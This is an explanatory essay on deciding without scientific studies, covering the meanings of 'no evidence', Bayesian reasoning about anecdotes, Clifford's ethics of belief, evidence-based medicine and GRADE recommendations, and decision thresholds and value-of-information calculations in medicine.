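# Acting on Intuition and Anecdote When There Are No Scientific Studies

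## What "no studies" means, and what people use instead

Acting on intuition and anecdote means deciding what to do based on one's own judgement and other people's stories, before anyone has run a scientific study of the question. People often do this, as when a parent tries a neighbour's cure for a baby's colic, or a doctor prescribes a drug for a condition in which nobody has tested it. Philosophers, statisticians and doctors disagree about when this makes sense, and how much that depends on what there is to gain or lose.

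Doctors have argued about this longest, largely because of evidence-based medicine (EBM), a movement named in 1992 that asked clinicians to base their decisions on research, above all on randomised trials. These trials assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison, so that other differences between the groups tend to balance out. How much room EBM left for anything else is disputed. According to *The Disunity of Evidence-Based Medicine*, the 1992 article that launched the term defined EBM by its rejection of reliance on clinical experience, expertise and biological theory. R. Scott Braithwaite, a physician at New York University, reads the founding papers differently, and insists in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (2013, reprinted in 2020) that EBM never meant to exclude experience and intuition.

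### Four things "no evidence" can mean

Braithwaite found the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" 3,055 times in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, and showed that it allows absurd but technically correct sentences. For example, there is no evidence to suggest that ambulances prevent more deaths than taxis among people with acute intestinal bleeding, because nobody has compared the two.

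Newspapers used the phrase in the same way about Covid. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected such headlines in a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*. Reporters wrote that there was no evidence of transmission between humans, none linking Covid to indoor dining, and no hard evidence that a new strain spread more easily. All three possibilities soon looked true. Other reporters used the same words about the claim that vaccines had killed 45,000 people, meaning that it was false. Readers whom the phrase had already misled about transmission, dining, and the new strain had little reason to find it reassuring about vaccines.

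Alexander distinguishes two meanings: nobody has checked, and people have checked and found the claim false. Two more lie between them.

Sometimes "no studies" simply means that nobody has looked. This is true of ambulances compared with taxis, and of Braithwaite's example of looking both ways before crossing a street. We can't infer the answer directly from the lack of studies, but the reason they are missing is sometimes a clue. Parachutes have no proper trial because no sane person would join the comparison group, while many herbal teas have none because nobody wanted to pay for one.

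In other cases researchers have studied a question thoroughly, but not by randomised trial. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its page on vaccines and autism to call "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out a link. It also pointed out that the research on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was only observational, meaning that researchers had compared people without assigning them to groups. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) cites more than 40 studies covering over 5.6 million people, by the American Academy of Pediatrics' count, and a Danish study of aluminium in vaccines with more than 1.2 million children. None of this research supported a link. Nobody will run a randomised trial, since it would mean withholding a vaccine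 that works. The CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but still called the claim not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026).

Observational studies vary widely in quality. The 2014 study that the CDC cited in favour of a link compared broad trends over time, while the Danish team used each child's own records. A large sample can make up for many weaknesses. Finke (2026), in *In Praise of Observational Evidence*, recalls that Laplace, working from 1.93 million birth records in 1781, could detect a difference of 0.38% between London and Paris in the proportion of boys. Very few randomised trials could detect a difference that small. But a large sample doesn't correct for differences between the people who get a treatment and those who don't. When Johannes Fibiger tested a diphtheria serum in 1898, he chose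 who received it by day of admission, so that doctors could not steer the sickest patients towards it.

Some trials are too small to show whether one treatment is better than another. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a comparison of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. Even if the treatments differed by as much as doctors cared about, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance. The researchers nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with a difference of 20 percentage points in cure rates. Such mistakes can delay the use of effective treatments. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after a heart attack, only five reached significance, and doctors were slow to adopt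 the treatment. The pooled results showed that it cut deaths by 22%.

Trials can also be inconclusive because participants did not do what the researchers asked. Many commentators read a 2023 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, as proof that masks don't work. Its editor-in-chief replied, in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023), that the results were inconclusive. The trials tested encouragement to wear masks, and in the most heavily weighted one 42.3% of the encouraged group wore them, against 13.3% of the others. The pooled data on laboratory-confirmed infection were compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about two-fifths. The reviewers were firmer and thought that masks in the community probably made little or no difference. In 2024, after talking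 to them, Cochrane dropped its request for a reworded summary.

In the last group of cases, researchers have done good studies and found no effect. This is what reporters meant by "no evidence" that vaccines cause miscarriage. The autism research belongs here too, even though it is not randomised, because a study's design is separate from its result. The CDC's wording blurs the two. Braithwaite worries most about the opposite confusion, in which a doctor or insurer refuses a treatment as if it had been disproved when the question is still open. He wants doctors to say which they mean: that the evidence is inconclusive and they don't know; that it is inconclusive but their experience points one way; that studies have shown no benefit; or that the choice is close and depends on the patient.

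### Stories, hunches and base rates

Braithwaite's second phrase, which appeals to experience, covers most of what people fall back on. Some of it is anecdote, meaning reports of one or a few cases collected without a plan or a comparison group. In a comment on *Six dangerous words*, a hospital-infection blog's post about Braithwaite's essay, one reader described moving to a new country and finding carpets in an intensive care unit for premature babies. A senior colleague proudly defended them, saying there was no evidence of harm. The story is a typical anecdote because we can't tell from it how many units reason this way or whether those babies caught more infections.

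Intuition is a quick judgement whose grounds the person cannot fully state, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. It differs from a short argument, which anyone can write down and check step by step. Alexander's claim that a mask which stops droplets would slow a disease spread by droplets is a short argument, though he calls it intuitively obvious. Not everyone shares Braithwaite's respect for experience. *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (BMJ, 2013) reproduced his essay and included a colleague's reply that the three most dangerous words for clinicians are "In my experience".

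People also use the base rate, meaning how often similar claims prove true or similar treatments work. In Alexander's example, everyone should be sure that Henry VIII had a spleen because people have spleens, even though probably nobody ever examined his.

Bayes' rule puts these materials together. It works on credences, a credence being how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. It also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write the starting credence as odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio, and the result is the new odds:

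new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a friend's back pain went away within a month of starting some herbal tablets. If one such remedy in ten works, the odds that the tablets work start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that 80% of people would recover within the month if the tablets worked, and 50% if they didn't, because back pain often passes. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The likelihood ratio is 80/50, or 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 9, a probability of about 15%. The story has raised the probability by half, but the tablets still probably don't work. Someone who started out thinking that half of such remedies work would end at 62%, so two people who argue about an anecdote may actually disagree about the base rate.

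The rule also explains why hundreds of people who report alien abductions persuade so few others. The base rate of real abductions is tiny, and some people would tell such stories even if there were no aliens. Alexander goes further with homeopathy, setting aside ninety favourable peer-reviewed studies because chemistry makes the claim so improbable. He is surely right about homeopathy, but generalising this approach is risky because anyone confident enough in a prior opinion can use it to dismiss studies they dislike.

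Real evidence often shifts opinion only a little. Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* contrasts a "no evidence" headline about whether a new Covid variant was less lethal with how forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus responded to the same study. They lowered their probability that the variant was less lethal from 72% to 63%, a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. It later rose to 80%.

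### When finding nothing counts

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," the title of a paper by Altman and Bland, is a common motto, but it holds only some of the time. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, worked out when it fails. If bear tracks are more probable where a bear has been, then a lack of tracks is more probable where no bear has been. Looking for tracks and finding none therefore lowers the credence that a bear came by. This argument requires an actual search. Someone who never looks at the snow will see no tracks either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their credence should not change. Likewise, if nobody has looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of known side effects is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe.

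A search that could have found something but didn't is some evidence that the thing is absent, but it is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found it. If you think there is a 30% chance that a bear visited, you might look for tracks that only a bear would leave. In fresh snow, where a careful look would reveal a visit 90% of the time, finding no tracks lowers that chance to 4%. In patchy slush, where the same look would reveal a visit 5% of the time, it lowers the chance only to 29%.

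If the hoped-for difference was real, the trial of 100 patients had a 95% chance of missing it. If there was no difference, it also had a 95% chance of a non-significant result, because the usual threshold gives a false positive one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the verdict "not significant" alone should not have changed anyone's mind. If the trial had had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, a non-significant result would have had a likelihood ratio of about one-ninth, enough to lower a credence from 50% to below 10%.

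Not everyone thinks this covers scientific practice. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that scientists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence although they seldom had much chance of finding any. Brewer defends them on pragmatic grounds, because the appeal gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That seems a better reason to pursue a line of research than to be confident of the answer.

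### Believing, accepting and doing

Whether to take the herbal tablets depends on their cost and possible harms as well as the 15% credence that they work. If they are cheap and harmless, a 15% chance of relief may be enough, but if they can damage the liver it probably isn't. Braithwaite argues that, without studies, holding back makes sense where an intervention could do harm or use up large resources, and going ahead may make sense where it would do neither. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they doubt that missing evidence justifies inaction when the public may be exposed to a hazard.

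Acceptance lies between belief and action. It means treating a claim as true when reasoning or acting, whether or not one believes it. A doctor who sees a feverish patient with a stiff neck may accept that the illness is bacterial meningitis and plan accordingly until tests rule it out, even though she thinks something milder is more likely. Philosophers dispute how sharply belief and acceptance can be separated, but the distinction is useful even in ordinary quarrels, where one person says "there's no evidence it works," which is about belief, and the other replies "what have I got to lose?", which is about action.

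People take roughly four views on how to act without studies. Some would wait for studies, because they think a claim nobody has properly tested generally should not guide action. Others would use whatever evidence exists to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, then choose the option with the better expected result. A third group would rely on experience, and accept a practitioner's judgement and remembered cases as justification even when nobody can turn them into numbers. The fourth group would base the decision on the worst possible outcome, so that a possible grave harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved that the harm is real.

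## The case for waiting for studies

The best-known argument against relying on untested claims comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William K. Clifford. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send out a ship full of emigrants. The ship is old, poorly built and often in need of repair, and the owner wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that she has come home from many voyages and that Providence will surely protect the families on board. He watches her leave with a light heart, and when she sinks in mid-ocean he collects the insurance.

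Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed that his ship was safe. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths anyway, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Past voyages were some evidence, but he used them to quiet his doubts when he could have had the ship examined. Clifford argues that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had been sound and made the crossing, because guilt depends on how he came by his belief. He "would only have been not found out". Likewise, if a parent gives a baby an untested remedy and the baby comes to no harm, that doesn't show that the decision was reasonable.

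Clifford thinks the owner had a duty to have the ship examined before she sailed, however certain he was that she was safe. Clifford also blames him for the belief itself. He argues that someone who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, can't investigate fairly, and that a belief with no effect today may guide what a person does later.

Clifford extends this to beliefs that seem to harm nobody. A thief who takes a small sum may do little damage, but he makes himself dishonest, and a society of thieves falls apart. Likewise, a man who believes something on poor evidence may happen to be right, but he makes himself credulous. His neighbours notice that he doesn't care whether what he hears is true, and they become readier to deceive him. A society of such people would lose the habit of testing things. Clifford concludes that believing anything on insufficient evidence is "wrong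 always, everywhere, and for anyone". He says that a man too busy to study the evidence should not form a belief.

Clifford gives no evidence for his claim that one careless belief leads to others, and many people read their horoscopes and still have their brakes checked. He is more convincing about how beliefs spread. A mother who is sure that a herbal tea cured her baby's colic will tell other parents, some of whose babies will also get better, and soon the whole neighbourhood believes the tea works.

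Clifford says we may believe what someone tells us without checking it ourselves, if we have reasonable grounds to think that she knows the matter and is telling the truth as she knows it. Few anecdotes about cures pass this test. The mother can be honest about her baby's recovery without being in a position to know that the tea caused it.

### Why evidence-based medicine distrusted experience

Clifford's argument has particular force in medicine because a doctor's untested beliefs affect every patient she treats. The Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group (1992) launched evidence-based medicine with an article, *Evidence-Based Medicine*, announcing that the new approach "de-emphasizes intuition, unsystematic clinical experience, and pathophysiologic rationale as sufficient grounds for clinical ...". Pathophysiologic rationale is reasoning from mechanism, or inferring what a treatment ought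 to do from how the body works. The group thus left all three a place in medicine but denied that a doctor could rely on them alone.

The article illustrates the change with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. Under the old approach, a junior doctor asks a senior one, who says that the risk is high but can't put a number on it, and the patient goes home vaguely frightened. Under the new approach, the junior doctor searches the medical literature, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68. She can then tell him that his risk is between 43% and 51% in the first year, and that it will probably fall below 20% if he goes 18 months without a seizure.

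The Working Group objected that experience can mislead when nobody records it systematically. In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this happens. A doctor who sees a patient recover after a treatment may credit the treatment, although the patient would have recovered anyway. And a doctor who sees few patients may miss a real but small benefit. The Working Group's own example of aspirin after a heart attack illustrates the second problem. About 4% of these patients have another major vascular event within a year, and aspirin cuts that risk by a quarter. A doctor who gave it to 100 patients would therefore see three events on average instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance by clinical instinct.

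Reasoning from mechanism can go wrong because the body is more complicated than a doctor's explanation of it. Jones and colleagues cite the philosopher Jeremy Howick, who blames such reasoning for bloodletting, putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, and the use of certain drugs for irregular heartbeats.

Jones and colleagues think that evidence-based medicine has gone too far in dismissing mechanisms. They argue that to establish that a treatment causes recovery, researchers need to show both that the two are correlated and that some mechanism can explain the correlation. They add that researchers can study mechanisms as rigorously as anything else, sometimes even in randomised trials. Their argument helps when researchers have studied the mechanism but not the treatment, for example by measuring in a laboratory how many droplets a mask stops, but it doesn't support a doctor who has only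 a plausible story.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In both examples, evidence was available. The shipowner could have ordered an overhaul, and the junior doctor found her study in half an hour. Neither example shows what to do when evidence is unavailable. Clifford and the Working Group are both less strict about that situation than their reputations suggest.

In the second part of his essay, Clifford argues that his principle wouldn't leave us afraid to put one foot in front of the other. He says it is often "our duty to act upon probabilities" even when the evidence doesn't justify belief, because acting and observing the results is how we get evidence that may justify belief later. By this reasoning, a person can try the herbal tea without believing that it works.

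This permission has limits, because it depends on our learning something from the action. Someone who gives the tea once, to a baby whose colic would have passed anyway, learns almost nothing, but would learn a little more by giving it on some days and not on others and writing down how long the baby cries. The shipowner might have claimed that he too was acting on probabilities and would soon observe the result. Clifford would surely have rejected this argument, since an inspection would have answered the question without risking anyone's life. But Clifford gives no general rule for how probable a claim must be, or how much harm is tolerable, before we may act on it.

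The Working Group likewise accepted that many parts of medicine will never be adequately tested, and thought clinical experience particularly important there. It said doctors must be ready to live with uncertainty and to make decisions while knowing relatively little about their effects. In its example of a patient with pneumonia, nobody had systematically studied how long to give antibiotics, so the teacher recommends ten days, including three by drip, and tells the students that this is arbitrary and that a somewhat shorter or longer course would be just as reasonable. The group also warned teachers against the nihilism of treating every study that isn't randomised as worthless.

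A sensible advocate of waiting accepts that people will sometimes act without studies, but asks them to look for evidence first, to say so when they are guessing, and not to turn the guess into a rule for everyone else.

### GRADE's five exceptions

GRADE, the system that most guideline panels use to rate evidence, makes these demands more precise. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes two separate judgements. The panel first rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, and the panel adjusts the rating for problems such as studies that disagree. It then decides whether to make a strong or weak recommendation. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a strong recommendation implies that all or almost all fully informed patients would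 choose the treatment, while a weak (or conditional) one implies that most would but some wouldn't. A panel that is unsure what a treatment does can seldom be confident that nearly everyone would want it, so GRADE discourages strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence.

It allows five exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for software that guideline panels use, describes them as cases where the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved its advice wrong.

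Two of the exceptions can justify recommending a treatment, and one of them covers life-threatening situations. The World Health Organization (WHO) strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for people with avian flu, although the evidence came from seasonal flu. Avian flu kills many of the people who catch it, and doctors had no effective alternative, so patients had little to lose if the drug didn't work.

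The other is for a choice between two treatments that seem to work equally well, when good evidence shows that one is less harmful or cheaper. MALT lymphoma is a cancer that can develop in the stomach after infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Doctors used to treat it with radiation or by removing the stomach. Weak evidence suggests that antibiotics against the bacterium produce about as many complete responses as those treatments, and good evidence shows that they do much less harm. UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook, therefore strongly recommended starting with antibiotics. Waiting for better studies would have meant continuing surgery and radiation.

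The remaining three exceptions justify advice against a treatment. The first is uncertain benefit combined with well-established harm or cost, and *GRADE guidelines: 15* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of head-to-toe scans for cancer. The second is equal benefit with a possible extra risk. Good evidence shows that several drugs for high blood pressure in pregnancy work equally well, but weak evidence suggests that two types, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, cause more harm, so the paper supports a strong recommendation against those two. The last is a possible catastrophe. Testosterone strengthens the bones and muscles of men who lack it, but weak evidence suggests that it helps prostate cancer to spread, and the US Endocrine Society recommended against giving it to men with that disease.

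It is easier to believe that a panel would have little regret in some of these cases than in others. If full-body scans turned out to save many lives, a panel that had strongly advised against them might regret it a great deal. Whether it should give that advice anyway depends on how it weighs missed cancers against the known harms and costs of scanning, which can't be settled by rating the evidence.

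### How often panels go beyond the exceptions

Many panels ignore these limits. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) reports that 160 of the 289 strong recommendations in WHO guidelines that used GRADE between 2007 and 2012 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. P. E. Alexander, Brito and colleagues sorted those 160 in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016) and found that only 25 fitted one of the five exceptions. The panels had underrated the evidence for another 33, and 29 were good practice statements, meaning advice so plainly sensible that a formal review would add little. The remaining 73, almost half, should have been weak recommendations.

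Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, examined US guidelines on heart disease and cancer. They found 354 strong recommendations based on weak evidence, of which 66 fitted one of GRADE's exceptions and 288 did not. Recommendations that panels described as based on expert consensus were more likely to fall outside the exceptions. By my count of their figures, about 85% of the 354 favoured the intervention, even though most of the exceptions are reasons to hold back.

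Other guidelines do better. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined Irish national guidelines, where 96 of 151 strong recommendations had weak evidence or no studies behind them. Of those 96, 78 had at least some studies, and roughly seven in ten of the 78 fitted an exception, usually the one for life-threatening situations. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, which partly explains the difference. But none of the panels had cited an exception, so the researchers supplied the justification afterwards.

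*Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large count, covers 7,582 recommendations from 23 US medical societies. Of the strong recommendations, 73% rested on less than strong evidence. This figure overstates the problem because it includes moderate evidence, which is generally acceptable under GRADE. About 40% had weak evidence, no evidence, or evidence that nobody had rated.

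WHO panel members interviewed for P. E. Alexander's doctoral thesis (2015) said they made strong recommendations on evidence they had formally rated as weak because they doubted the value of conditional recommendations, faced political pressures, or felt confident in the treatment anyway. Their doubts have some basis, since Chong and colleagues cite research showing that countries adopt the WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. But feeling confident despite a low rating is close to what the shipowner did, unless the panel can say what its confidence rests on.

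Overstating the evidence can also prevent anyone from improving it. *When Strong Recommendations Rest on Weak Evidence* (2026) looks at apheresis, a procedure that draws a patient's blood, removes one component and returns the rest. A third of the 166 uses in the 2023 guidelines carry strong recommendations, but only 8% have high-quality evidence. Once a guideline strongly recommends a treatment, doctors may feel it is unethical to randomly assign patients to go without it. Clifford let people act on probabilities in order to get evidence, but a firm recommendation can keep them from getting it.

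### Making expert opinion explicit

Because panels rely on opinion, some researchers would rather have it labelled than banned. Tustumi, Calthorpe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reviews, expert opinions, consensus statements, position papers, protocols, and evidence-based guidelines* that German medical societies already classify whole guidelines by how they were developed. An S1 guideline rests on expert opinion alone, while an S3 guideline combines a systematic review with a formal procedure for reaching agreement.

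*The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each recommendation with one of four classes, and fixes the verbs that a panel may use in each. It reports that 66% of guideline organisations use expert opinion, mainly when evidence is lacking. So do 42% of those that use GRADE, even though GRADE treats opinion as a way of interpreting evidence, not as a separate basis for advice. As a result, readers can't tell whether "very low certainty" means a few poor studies or none.

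| Class | What the recommendation rests on | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| I | Studies that compare the options and directly address the question | "Recommend" or "suggest" |
| II | Comparative studies of, for example, different patients or a related treatment | Usually "suggest"; "recommend" where GRADE allows it |
| III | Studies of a group of patients with no comparison group | "Consider"; "suggest" in exceptional cases |
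| IV | Case reports, reasoning from mechanism, or the panel's own experience | "Consider" only |

Anecdote and intuition belong in Class IV. For every class except the first, the panel must also complete a checklist that records why advice is needed, that direct comparative evidence is missing or insufficient, and how the panel reached its conclusion. If the panel can't meet all the conditions, it should make no recommendation and say why.

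This would let readers distinguish a guess from a finding, but the wording rules sometimes seem too cautious. Taken literally, they would allow a panel with only physics and accident reports as evidence to advise people jumping from aircraft only to "consider" a parachute. GRADE's good practice statements, which the framework keeps, would presumably cover that case, but less obvious cases would be harder. The framework also doesn't prevent strong recommendations based on weak evidence in Classes I and II, as Nagavci and colleagues admit. They refined it using 30 published recommendations but didn't measure how often reviewers agreed, and no working panel has tested it yet.

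### Sufficient for what?

A more basic objection is that "sufficient evidence" means nothing until one says what the evidence has to be sufficient for. The old ship's record might be good enough to justify towing her empty to the next port, but not to justify filling her with families. GRADE's definition of certainty also depends on the purpose. Schünemann and colleagues explain that in a review of the evidence, certainty means confidence that an estimate is close to the truth, while in a guideline it means confidence that the estimate is adequate to support a recommendation. Suppose studies show a drug prevents between 10% and 40% of deaths. That range is too wide for a reviewer who wants to know the size of the effect, but it is enough for a panel that would recommend the drug even at 10%.

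In the third part of his essay, Clifford says that an inference gives us the right to believe its conclusion when only the truth of that conclusion could reconcile what we have seen with the uniformity of nature. Recovery from back pain after taking herbal tablets fails this test. Most trials fail it too, because a statistically significant result can still be due to chance. By this standard, we could hardly ever believe that a treatment works, and nearly all of medicine would consist of acting on probabilities. Clifford permits acting on probabilities, but then his principle about belief no longer tells us when to wait.

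The best reply is that the standard should be fixed in advance, because people who set it case by case will set it where it suits them, as the shipowner would have. Jones and colleagues cite an argument by Andreoletti and Teira that a simple rule, such as approving a drug after two positive randomised trials, is harder to manipulate than a standard that calls for judgement. The record of the WHO and US panels supports this. They had some discretion and often went beyond it, in the US guidelines mostly in favour of intervening. A fixed rule therefore makes sense where the person deciding stands to gain from a yes, as a drug company does.

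But somebody still has to choose the rule, and a rule that suits one decision can be disastrous for another. Requiring two positive trials is reasonable for a new pill against mild headaches, but for avian flu the same rule would leave patients to die while doctors waited, much as some heart-attack patients went without clot-dissolving drugs. William James, the American philosopher who answered Clifford in 1896, thought that some choices can't wait for proof. To decide which choices can wait, we have to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of waiting wrongly. This comparison gives an action threshold, the credence above which acting has a better expected result than not acting.

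## The case for acting on the best available estimate

Someone who turns down an untested treatment until a study appears is choosing to go without it in the meantime. That may be the right choice, but it has consequences too. Decision theorists therefore see no reason to require stronger evidence for acting than for waiting. They use whatever evidence there is to compare what is likely to happen under each option, and choose the one with the best expected result.

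Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses to the station, which are about equally comfortable. Past journeys suggest that she would catch the train 70% of the time on the downtown bus and 67% of the time on the crosstown bus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A researcher could ask for more data before saying which bus is faster, but the statistician has to choose before her train leaves. She should take the downtown bus, even if its advantage were only half a percentage point, since the alternative is to toss a coin.

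### How sure one has to be

The expected result (or expected value) of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a person gives credence p to the claim that a treatment works. Using it brings a gain B if the claim is true and a harm H if it is false, and doing nothing counts as zero. B and H should include everything the person cares about, such as the price, the side effects, and any better treatment they would give up. The expected result of acting is then

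p × B − (1 − p) × H

Acting beats doing nothing when this is above zero, which means that pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and dividing by B + H gives the action threshold:

p* = H / (B + H)

Suppose we have a credence of 0.3 that a treatment works, and it brings a gain of 10 if it does and a harm of 2 if it doesn't. The threshold credence for acting is 2/12, or 0.17, so it makes sense to act even though the treatment probably doesn't work. The expected result is 3 − 1.4 = 1.6. If the harm is 30 instead, the threshold rises to 30/40, or 0.75, and the expected result of acting is 3 − 21 = −18, so the right decision on the same evidence is not to act.

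The formula comes from medicine. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the economist Charles Manski lists papers by the doctors Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980 among the formula's early statements. In their problem, the doctor knows what the treatment does but isn't sure that the patient has the disease. B is the gain from treating a sick patient, and H is the harm from treating a healthy one. The algebra is the same when the doctor is sure of the disease but unsure of the treatment.

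The ratio of gain to harm is often easier to think about than the size of either. Under the formula, a credence of 15% justifies trying the herbal tablets for back pain only if relief would be worth at least 5.7 times as much as the cost and trouble of taking them for nothing. The World Health Organization's advice to give oseltamivir for avian flu also fits the formula, because the potential gain is so large that even a low credence in the drug is enough.

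A threshold for acting also implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Vickers and colleagues mention 10% as a widely accepted risk of high-grade prostate cancer for offering a biopsy, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They doubt that many men would insist on a 30% risk before having a biopsy, which would mean treating a missed cancer as only a little more than twice as bad.

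Doctors seem to think in roughly this way without doing the arithmetic. *How do physicians decide to treat* found that their decisions appear to follow a threshold, though a model combining intuition with calculation fitted those decisions better than expected utility alone.

Everyday decisions often don't require even a rough threshold. In *Probabilistic Acceptance* (1997), the philosopher Henry Kyburg considers decisions in which the ratio of possible loss to possible gain always lies between 1:3 and 3:1. The threshold then never exceeds 75%, so someone who is 75% sure of a claim can act as if it were certain. This shortcut fails when the stakes are much more lopsided, as with a tablet that might cause liver failure.

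### What it is worth to find out

If B and H both become 100 times larger, p* stays the same. The threshold depends on the ratio of possible harm to possible gain, so high stakes alone don't require more certainty before acting. But they do make it more important to find out whether the claim is true.

To see how much more, suppose the person could learn for certain, before deciding, whether the treatment works. They would use it only if it did, so their expected result before learning the answer would be pB. Without that knowledge, they get either zero or pB − (1 − p)H, whichever is better. The difference is the value of perfect information:

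value of perfect information = the smaller of pB and (1 − p)H

Someone who would otherwise have acted gains by avoiding the harm when the claim is false, which is worth (1 − p)H on average. Someone who would otherwise have held back gains the benefit when the claim is true, which is worth pB. With a credence of 0.3, the figures are:

| Case | B | H | Action threshold | Expected result of acting | Value of perfect information |
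|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Severe harm | 10 | 30 | 0.75 | −18 | 3 |
| Mild harm, stakes × 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.17 | 160 | 140 |
| Severe harm, stakes × 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.75 | −1,800 | 300 |

A study that cost 20 would be a waste in the first two cases but well worth it in the last two. The stakes might be larger because one person has a more serious illness, or because a hundred people have the same illness. A parent with one colicky baby has little reason to run a trial of herbal tea, but a health service that advises thousands of parents may have good reason to run one, even though its threshold for recommending the tea is the same as the parent's.

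Information is most valuable when the credence is exactly at the threshold for acting, because the choice is hardest there. It has little value when the credence is so high or so low that no likely finding would change the decision.

No real study gives perfect information, so the formula gives the most that research could be worth. Dakin and Wordsworth, in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, calculated this maximum for a Scottish trial of couples with unexplained infertility. They assumed that 16,950 couples could benefit each year for ten years and that a birth was worth £10,000 to the health service. On those assumptions, removing all doubt about whether to offer insemination would have been worth £11.4 million.

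Testing has costs, and these create a second threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) divides patients into those whom a doctor should leave alone, those she should test, and those she should treat without testing. In the case of mild harm, suppose that a perfectly accurate test costs 0.5. It is worth using when both pB and (1 − p)H are more than 0.5, which means a credence between 5% and 75%. With stakes 100 times larger and a test at the same price, it is worth using at any credence from 0.05% to 99.75%. (The 1980 paper's own formulas also allow for the test's errors and risks.)

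This explains why Clifford's shipowner decided wrongly, whether or not he was entitled to his belief. Even if he had been right to think the ship was 95% likely to make the crossing, he was risking hundreds of lives to save the price of an inspection.

### Why statistical significance should not decide

According to Dakin and Wordsworth, the health economist Karl Claxton argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. Net benefit is the value of the health gained minus the cost. On this view, uncertainty should affect what researchers study next, but not which treatment patients get today.

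The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) gives three reasons for acting on the best available estimate. The health service has to pay for one treatment or the other, so it can't put off the choice. Rejecting a better treatment harms patients as much as adopting one that is worse by the same amount. And it makes no difference to patients which treatment was already in use.

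In the infertility trial, insemination led to six more births per 100 women than no treatment, at about £5,600 for each additional birth. The difference in births was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Health economists used to treat the two options as equally effective in such cases and choose the cheaper one, which here was no treatment. But surveys have found that people value a birth in this situation at £10,000 or more, so Dakin and Wordsworth conclude that insemination was the better choice on the evidence available.

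Manski makes a similar case against significance tests in medicine. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment but a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, and he finds nothing in the theory of testing to justify the difference. The tests also leave out how much patients would lose from each mistake. He would rather judge a rule for choosing treatments by its regret, meaning the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by how much worse it is. After a trial comparing two treatments, choosing the one that did better usually comes close to minimising the largest possible regret.

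Trials can be much smaller if they are designed to limit regret, the expected loss from choosing the worse treatment. Manski and Tetenov reexamined a trial of 1,939 melanoma patients that compared removing lymph nodes with keeping them under observation. Its designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference in survival, a regret of 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit, even after allowing for the swelling that surgery can cause.

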